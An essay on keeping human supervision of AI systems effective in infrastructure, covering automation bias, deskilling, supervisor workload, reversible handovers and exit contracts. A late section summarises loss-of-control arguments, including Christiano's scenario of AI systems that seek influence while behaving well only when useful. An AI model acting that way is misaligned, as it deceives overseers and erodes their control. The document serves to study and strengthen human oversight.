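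Liability gives the weakest protection in fire inspection. California, for example, exempts public bodies from liability for failing to inspect private property for safety hazards or inspecting it negligently. Legislators have a reason for such rules, since a department that had to pay for every fire in an uninspected building might stop inspecting altogether. The building's owner can still be liable, but a department whose ranking wrongly leaves out dangerous buildings may never face a claim. It has no financial reason to look for the error unless the council that funds it asks for the results of random inspections.

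## Keeping human supervision effective

Contracts and laws often require someone to supervise an AI system, but appointing a supervisor does not by itself prevent injuries. To stop a harmful decision, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, have the authority to act, and act before the harm occurs. Because all four conditions must hold, a supervisor who meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, stops only about 66% of harmful decisions.

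### Four conditions, five tasks

| Task | Notice | Understand | Act in time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Queues are visible, but long waits on foot raise no alarm | Usually, since a timing plan is short | Yes, if someone is watching | Engineers can restore the old plan |
| Air traffic flow planning | Difficult if the forecast misses an overload | Partly, since nobody can recompute the forecast | Usually, with hours to spare | Local managers can refuse advice; the sector controller's power is unclear |
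| Driverless tractor | Mostly when the tractor raises an alert | Usually, from a camera image | Rarely | Yes, if the supervisor can stop it without asking |
| Factory scheduling | Only by checking when inspections really took place | Difficult with hundreds of jobs | Yes, with days or weeks to spare | Often weak when an order is late |
| Fire inspection | Rarely, since an unvisited dangerous building looks like a safe one | Easier with a points system than a complex model | Yes, with months to spare | A marshal can add a building, if there is staff to visit it |

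An owner should spend money on the weakest condition. For the tractor, that is time to react. Research on partly automated cars, summarised in *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, suggests that drivers can usually take over if they have five seconds before a collision, while three seconds is critical. A tractor at 10 km/h covers 14 metres in five seconds. Those drivers were already facing the road, but a remote supervisor may be looking at another tractor's camera, so the tractor has to stop by itself. In fire inspection, the problem is noticing the building at all, so faster reactions would not help.

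People can have formal authority to override a system but be penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career, even when managers measure output. A factory planner whose bonus depends on punctual orders may be free to insist on an inspection but lose money by doing so. Pressure for output also weakens approval, because people who must approve every decision quickly start to approve without looking.

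### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why supervision fails. It deals mainly with industrial processes such as chemical production. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

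Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. Yet automation tends to fail when something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual to take over.

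The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor summoned by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer processes more information than a person can, the operator cannot check its reasoning as it works, only whether the result seems acceptable.

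Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because its operators get so little practice. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. For example, a traffic engineer who has only approved signal plans may miss a bad one that a predecessor who timed signals by hand for 20 years might spot at a glance.

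The argument is weaker where people still do most of the work. If a model chooses which buildings a fire inspector visits, the inspector still practises inspection and loses practice only in choosing buildings.

### Experiments on taking over and automation bias

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to move one. For the others, the software resolved conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

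The two groups caught similar shares of the conflicts the software missed, but students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to catch them. An airliner at 500 knots flies about 3 kilometres in that time. Students also caught fewer when they felt busier or more tired than usual. Professional controllers might do better, but the software missed one conflict in five, which gave the students frequent reminders to stay alert, and supervisors of a reliable system get few such reminders.

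Boredom affects people in real vehicles too. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, 43.8% of the test operators in driverless taxis said they felt bored and tired after an hour. The survey did not measure how many hazards they missed.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can also make people overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A traffic centre therefore encourages its engineers to accept bad plans if accepting a plan takes one click but rejecting it takes a written explanation.

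Automation bias is easy to miss because average results can improve despite it. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. At those rates, students' average accuracy would improve with any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time, even though they would become worse at the supervisor's job of catching its mistakes.

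Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that detected bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. A traffic engineer with time to check may therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest.

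### The endoscopists who lost the AI

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

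The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed between the two periods. The centres performed almost twice as many procedures in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they searched. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or the later patients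 had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

Later studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years, but it covered a single centre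 and the system's developers were on the research team, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

The Polish result is a reason to test for lost skill in infrastructure work, but its percentages do not apply there. The most similar task is searching a tractor's camera images for a person, because the supervisor, like the doctors, is looking for something easy to overlook. Planning air traffic or a factory's week uses different skills and allows more time. The doctors also continued to perform the whole procedure themselves, whereas a farm worker whose tractor drives itself stops driving altogether. By Bainbridge's argument, the farm worker could therefore lose more skill.

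### One supervisor and eight tractors

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor can have too much to do. Suppose one person watches eight driverless tractors, and each raises an alert about every 40 minutes that takes the supervisor 3 minutes to clear. Together they raise about 12 alerts an hour, which take about 36 minutes to clear.

That leaves 24 minutes spare, but some alerts coincide. The table shows what happens when the farm doubles its fleet without hiring another supervisor. The last three rows come from a standard queueing formula, in which running and clearing times vary randomly and a stopped tractor raises no new alerts.

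| | 8 tractors | 16 tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts an hour, if none had to wait | 12 | 24 |
| Work needed to clear them | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Alerts that arrive while the supervisor is busy | 47% | 87% |
| Average wait before the supervisor responds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Tractors running at any moment | 7 | 12 |

A second supervisor would keep 14 of the 16 tractors running. With only one, four stand idle on average, and the owner will want them moving. Waiting is safe as long as the tractors stay stopped, but a supervisor with a growing queue may just glance at each image and press restart.

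The tractors also raise alerts only for what they detect, so a tractor that misses a crouching worker raises none. A supervisor who spent all 24 spare minutes of each hour looking at the eight camera feeds would see each feed for 3 minutes, or 5% of the time, which is far too little to back up the detector.

A farm should set the number of tractors per supervisor by its worst hours, such as a dusty afternoon when false alerts multiply. Vendors may point instead to the free time supervisors have when everything works. In *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface*, people who each directed three robots were typically busy for about a tenth of the time when the robots navigated themselves, compared with more than nine-tenths when they steered the robots by hand. But they were only sending robots to destinations, not handling several faults at once.

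### Practice without the AI system

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Operators can learn how a process behaves from a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the colonoscopies without the software after it was introduced, so they had far more manual practice than a tractor supervisor is likely to get. If their skill really declined, practice alone was not enough to preserve it. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops through feedback as well as use, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

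Practice should therefore include a way to find mistakes. A traffic manager could plan for one quiet day a month without the AI forecast, then compare the plan with the traffic that arrived. A factory planner could write a schedule by hand and run it through the feasibility checker. If the AI system is about equally useful every day, going without it on one working day in 20 means losing about 5% of its benefit.

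### Planted faults

An owner can also plant known faults in recordings or simulations and count how many the supervisor catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A farm could add footage of a crouching person to a practice feed. A fire department could put a building with a known chained exit near the bottom of a draft list and see whether the marshal objects.

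Measuring how often a supervisor misses faults takes many tests, because catching five planted faults in a row shows very little. By the rule of three, catching 30 in a row shows, with 95% confidence, that the supervisor misses fewer than one in ten faults of that kind.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. To preserve that trust, an owner who plants faults as tests can keep them away from live equipment and tell supervisors immediately afterwards which faults were planted. Supervisors may still become better at spotting planted faults than real ones, so the planted faults should vary.

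Teaching supervisors about automation bias is a weaker remedy. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors "to remain aware" of this bias, the only psychological bias the act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). But awareness may not change what people do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

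### Recording the human's judgement first

A supervisor who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

The same method would work in flow planning. Suppose a traffic manager predicts whether a sector will be overloaded, sees the AI forecast and then makes a final prediction. Over 200 cases, the manager corrects 30 wrong predictions and changes 12 right ones to wrong ones. The AI has helped overall, but those 12 cases show where it misleads people, and the owner would not find them by looking only at final decisions.

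This procedure is better at measuring automation bias than preventing it. Participants in the radiography study also committed to an answer first, but wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy. The procedure takes time, so a department might use it for a random tenth of decisions, and it is unsuitable for emergency stops.

### Fewer and better alarms

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested alarm filtering in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most participants were chemical engineering students. One group of about 20 saw every alarm, and another group of the same size used a system that filtered out the less critical ones.

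In two scenarios with few alarms, the groups had similar error rates. In a third, with a flood of alarms, the group with filtering made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer, although its adjustments were less accurate. The researchers made 31 comparisons between these groups, so one or two could look significant by chance. The result supports filtering during alarm floods but gives little reason to expect a benefit at other times.

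For the farm with 16 tractors, a detector that halved false alerts would bring the total back to about 12 an hour. The farm must check that the detector has not reduced alerts by failing to flag people. It can record the suppressed alerts and review a sample each week.

Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so some faults need an additional alarm. For example, a signal controller that gives a side street the longest permitted green every cycle may be compensating for a blocked lane, and it should alert an engineer before the queue becomes unmanageable.

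### When a human check makes things worse

Some people object that a human check can worsen a system that already outperforms the human, and there is evidence for this. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 92%. Apparently the physicians did not use much of the information the model could have provided.

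A human check can do harm if the supervisor introduces more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A supervisor corrects 10 of the errors but also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29. Errors rise from 20 to 39. The check would reduce errors only if the supervisor overturned fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions.

Human involvement does not always have this effect. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The result depends on how people and software divide the work. The objection also requires evidence that the AI system is better at the specific task. A fall in average traffic delay, for example, does not show that a system is better at keeping pedestrians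 safe.

If an owner has that evidence, having people routinely approve each decision may waste effort. They can instead audit a random sample of decisions and look for drift or a fault that affects every site.

Counting all errors equally can also be misleading, since stopping needlessly does far less harm than failing to detect a person. An owner can therefore let supervisors make a system more cautious but not less cautious. For example, they could stop a tractor, add a building to the inspection list or bring a machine's inspection forward. The 29 needless interventions in the example would then waste time and money, but the 10 useful ones could still prevent injuries.

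This rule works less well when no option is clearly the cautious one. A traffic manager who reroutes flights away from one sector may overload the next. Restarting a stopped tractor also means accepting more risk, so the farm should require the supervisor to confirm that the area is clear, even when many alerts are waiting.

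## How reliance grows and how to keep the handover reversible

Supervisors can refuse what an AI system proposes only if their organisation has another way to do the task. Most organisations lose that alternative gradually, through decisions that each make sense at the time.

### From advice to dependence

A handover often begins with the AI system giving advice, because the organisation is short of staff and advice seems to carry little risk. People check each recommendation and find that most are good.

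Checking starts to look wasteful as an AI system improves. If a check takes 10 minutes and one recommendation in 50 is bad, people spend more than 8 hours checking for each bad one they find. If the vendor improves the system until only one in 500 is bad, they spend about 83 hours. The system has become safer, but busy people have less reason to check carefully, so they start accepting its recommendations routinely.

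Once staff approve nearly everything the system proposes, approval only adds delay, so the organisation lets the system act within fixed limits. That may be sound if the limits are good, but it leaves staff with less to do. In the Traffic-R1 street trial, operators' working time fell sharply, and few employers would keep paying for the hours saved. They rarely need to dismiss anyone, because they can leave posts empty when people retire.

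In the last stage, the organisation can no longer do the task by hand because some staff have left and others are out of practice. It may also have expanded the task to include work that only the software can handle.

Organisations can stop or reverse a handover partway through. Boston reversed about a third of its signal changes, and Washington declined a model that predicted housing violations. Both still had staff who could do the work and measurements of how well the software performed.

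These systems can spread fast. SMART was extended nationally after 50 days, and Shanghai plans a fivefold increase in AI-timed junctions. But adoption figures only show how many sites use a system, and don't measure how much people could still do without it. The SANS Institute's survey on manual operations comes closer to measuring that, though much of the reliance it found is probably on ordinary automation.

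### What makes it hard to go back

Competition pushes private owners to delegate more to AI. If one factory uses AI to cut its planning staff, a rival has to match its costs or risk losing orders. A fire department has no rival, but it competes with other city services for money, and it has a weaker case for hiring another analyst when a model seems to do an analyst's work.

The loss of human skills can begin before the software works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment": firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. A city that expects to buy an AI signal system in 2028 may decide not to train a new engineer in 2026. If the purchase then falls through, the city has neither the system nor the engineer.

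Money already spent also influences whether a city keeps a system, although it shouldn't. If a city has paid $2 million for a system that performs badly, keeping it won't recover the money. The cost of switching is a real reason to stay, however, and a supplier can take advantage of it. If rebuilding the old method would cost the city $900,000, the supplier can add almost $180,000 a year to a five-year renewal before leaving becomes cheaper.

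Records and sensors change too. If a city installs cameras for its AI system and stops repairing the wire loops in the road, the old detector-based method still exists in the controller but has no data. A fire department has a similar problem if its only current list of buildings is inside the vendor's product.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that technologies often become locked in more because of coordination, sunk costs and routines than because they are better. He gives the example of railways in the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. If a state required every city to use one supplier's data format, that choice could similarly last for decades.

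### Five engineers and a hundred junctions

Suppose a city has 100 junctions and five engineers, each of whom can retime 20 junctions a year, so every junction can get a new plan annually. The city hands the work to an AI system, and over the next few years three engineers leave. At $150,000 each, the city's budget shows a saving of $450,000 a year, but the lost capacity to retime 60 junctions a year isn't recorded anywhere.

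Then the supplier closes and the system stops. The signals return to their fallback timetables, so nobody faces conflicting greens, but the timetables date from before the handover and traffic has since changed. The two remaining engineers can retime 40 junctions in the first year and need two and a half years to finish all 100.

Hiring more engineers helps only slowly. If the city takes six months to recruit three engineers, who then work at half speed for a year, the team retimes 55 junctions in the first year and needs about 19 months to finish all 100. This assumes that the city can find three engineers, which will be harder if other cities used the same supplier, because they will all be recruiting at once.

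### Britain's flight-plan failure

The failure of Britain's flight-plan processing on 28 August 2023 is a well-documented example of automation failing at a task that people could no longer do by hand, although no AI was involved. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the failure at NATS (En Route), or NERL, which runs the system.

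The software takes each flight plan, works out which part of the route crosses British airspace and sends the details to controllers. That day it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace and found the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the French point to the American one, so the aircraft seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The system shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

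In a busy hour the software typically processed 800 flight plans, while staff could process about 60 by hand. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for manual entry, because they were normally needed just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Staff used them mainly to update flights already in the air. The limit on flights fell from 360 an hour at 11:00 to 30 an hour by 13:00.

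NERL also depended on its supplier. Its engineers worked for more than four hours before contacting the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. One engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site.

The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the fallback was safe but expensive.

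NERL calculated that about 200 extra staff could have provided 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. They would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years and they prevented its entire cost. NERL also expected more manual entry to cause more errors. The review panel agreed that such a large manual capacity was not justified.

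The panel recommended cheaper measures instead. It said NERL should look for ways to keep more flights moving during a failure, match the number of engineers on site to the amount of traffic, and review how it tests software and where backups need different software. For a task this large, fast repair is a more realistic fallback than manual work, but a city with 100 junctions can still do much of the work by hand.

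### Whether local handovers could add up to a loss of control

Some researchers argue that many such handovers could eventually leave people without influence over the systems they depend on. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and less good at pursuing what they want, such as less crime. In his scenario, people at first notice the difference and correct the measure. As systems grow more complex, making these corrections becomes too hard for people, so they automate that too, and the same problem recurs.

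Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, in which some AI systems might learn to seek influence and behave well while that is useful to them. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when a first shock sets off others.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focuses on competition. In its main story, companies automate their management because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose business. By the time people want to stop the companies, people depend on them for basic needs. Critch tells several versions of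 the story, including one where managers are replaced first and another where engineers are. The order makes little difference because the competitive pressure is the same whoever takes each step, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough to stop the process.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep some of their goodwill. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work, every state could become similarly unresponsive. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken the remaining checks. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people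 could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system plans it.

The five infrastructure tasks can test parts of this argument. They support the point about measurement, since a signal optimiser that counts only vehicle delay keeps pedestrians waiting. A cap on pedestrians' waiting time fixes that problem however sophisticated the optimiser becomes, because it limits the optimiser's output. None of these tasks yet shows a measure that people can't correct, though that could change if cities let agents rewrite their own objectives.

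The evidence on competition is mixed. Competition strongly affects factories, but a public body can resist the pressure, as California has by keeping its operator rule for farm machinery through two petitions. The state still decides which machines run in its fields, although Critch could reply that manufacturers can and will sell elsewhere.

The claim that human work is a safeguard is partly right. Air traffic controllers can object to a planning tool and an engineer can refuse a timing plan, and that check is lost if an optimiser replaces them. A city council can set a minimum crossing time without a large engineering staff, but it needs somebody who can tell whether the system meets it. A city with no engineers left would have to ask the supplier whether its own product was safe, which is the most plausible local version of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

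This evidence falls well short of supporting the final steps, in which losses in different systems reinforce one another and become permanent. Britain's flight-plan system was back in service the same day. If several systems that depended on one supplier failed at once, they would be harder to repair, but the failure would still be far from permanent.

### The critics' replies

One reply is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people will understand the problem much better as it develops, that governments can regulate companies, and that few companies and states lead in AI, which should make coordination easier. It describes the disempowerment argument as most convincing when AI is misaligned or when power passes to a small group. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely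 than those scenarios. It also suggests that keeping decisions from an aligned AI may be a mistake if the AI would make them better than people do.

Having time to respond helps only if somebody is checking for problems. A fire department that has stopped making random inspections may go years without noticing that its ranking is wrong. The city in the earlier example has several years to replace its three engineers, but nothing alerts it to the loss when each one leaves.

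Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, though people also resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers used a strike to demand limits on AI. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States may take different paths. Lawmakers objected to SMART and the controllers' union complained, which supports the prediction of resistance, but the FAA extended the tool anyway. Jedlička's own account of lock-in suggests that resistance matters most before an organisation has reorganised its work around a system.

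Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. According to the magazine Prospect, one reason they give for the slow pace is safety, since tools that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real hospitals. Even a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. That may be true of whole industries, but a single agency can move quickly, as the FAA did. Jobs controlling AI also protect people only if the staff have enough skill and authority to refuse it.

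Elevators are perhaps the best example of a successful handover. Buildings once employed people to operate them, and almost no building could go back to that today. This reliance is acceptable because a mechanical brake stops a car that descends too fast, and people can usually take the stairs. A task can safely become impossible to do by hand if the automated system fails safely and people have another way to get the result.

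Autopilots are a less complete handover, since pilots stay on board and train for failures. Even so, in 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 lost control after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. Aviation became very safe overall through decades of accident investigation and compulsory training. Engineers can also thoroughly test the narrow machines in both examples, so these examples are better evidence about a traffic-signal optimiser than about a language-model agent.

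### A minimum manual capacity

The first step towards a reversible handover is to decide how much of the task people must still be able to do without the AI system, and how soon. The number of staff required is then

staff = amount of work / (work per person per year × years allowed)

If the city decides that its 60 busiest junctions need new plans within a year of a failure, and each engineer can retime 20 junctions a year, it needs three engineers. A fourth covers illness and resignations. The city can therefore let only one of its five engineers go. The remaining four need useful work, such as retiming the fallback plans and checking the AI system's limits.

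The minimum should depend on what would cause harm or heavy losses if left undone. A farm may need enough drivers to plant on time but can postpone mowing. A factory may need one planner who can schedule a week of essential orders and every required inspection. For a fire department, the minimum may be a current list of buildings with the date each was last visited, which costs very little to keep.

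### Days without the system

Practice keeps individuals skilled, but an organisation also has to test everything else that manual work depends on. In the British failure, engineers lacked clear documentation of how the systems connected, and one engineer's login was hard to verify. A drill on a quiet day could have revealed both problems.

The city could run five of its 100 junctions on their fallback timetables each working day, so that every junction gets a turn every four weeks. Engineers would find broken loops and outdated plans a few at a time. The results would also show whether the AI system still performs better than the timetables.

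About once a year, the organisation should rehearse a complete loss of the supplier's service. Staff disconnect the service, including its logins and maps, and try to do the minimum work from their own records. They should start with one site or one shift. Air traffic managers can use recorded traffic, because a bad plan on a live day could overload a controller.

### Contracts that allow an exit

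The time to negotiate an exit is before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. A buyer should ask for:

- a monthly copy of all data, settings and limits in a format that other products can read;
- equipment that keeps working if the supplier's server goes down;
- an expert on call at all hours during failures;
- a year's notice before support ends, with the documents needed to maintain the equipment;
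- help with moving to another product at a price fixed in advance.

A supplier that goes bankrupt may be unable to hand over data at the end of the contract as promised, so the buyer needs regular copies. Someone should load one into another tool each year to check that the copy works. After Monarch stopped making tractors, its customers had to look for service documents.

### Permissions that expire

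Most permissions continue until somebody cancels them, so a busy organisation keeps them by default. With an expiry date, a permission ends unless somebody renews it. For example, a city might let its AI system change the length of green lights for 12 months. After that, the system would go back to only giving advice unless an official who doesn't run the project renewed the permission, based on a recent drill and the safety record.

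A city should stagger the expiry dates so that 100 junctions don't return to manual approval on the same morning, and it should avoid dates during a festival or the storm season. Officials may still renew permissions without reading the evidence. But if the city finds that it can't cope without a permission even for a quiet week, it relies on the system more than it intended.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI often mean giving up some of its benefits, and that the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get around the limits. Short, cheap drills and ordinary renewal dates are therefore more likely to last than a rule requiring full manual staffing.

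### Indicators and set points

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across society, for instance by the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. One organisation can measure its own reliance more easily. The city with 100 junctions might use these indicators:

| Indicator | Set point | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions that staff could retime in a year | Fewer than 60 | Hire or train an engineer |
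| Engineers who have retimed a junction by hand in the past year | Fewer than 3 | Assign manual retiming to the others |
| Age of the oldest fallback timetable | More than 2 years | Retime that junction by hand |
| Share of wire loops that work | Below 95% | Repair loops before buying more cameras |
| Time to load the supplier's data into another tool | More than a week | Withhold renewal until the supplier fixes the export |

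Whenever an indicator passes its set point, the city should also stop adding junctions to the AI system until the indicator recovers. Without this rule, managers can note the decline every quarter and do nothing about it.

Somebody also has to compare the figures across organisations. Suppose ten cities each lay off their engineers and sign a contract with the same consulting firm, which can retime 100 junctions a year. Each city can truthfully report that it has access to enough capacity. But if they all use the same AI supplier and it fails, the firm can retime only ten junctions for each city in the first year. No city could discover this shortfall from its own records, but a state transport department could find it by asking every city who would do the work.
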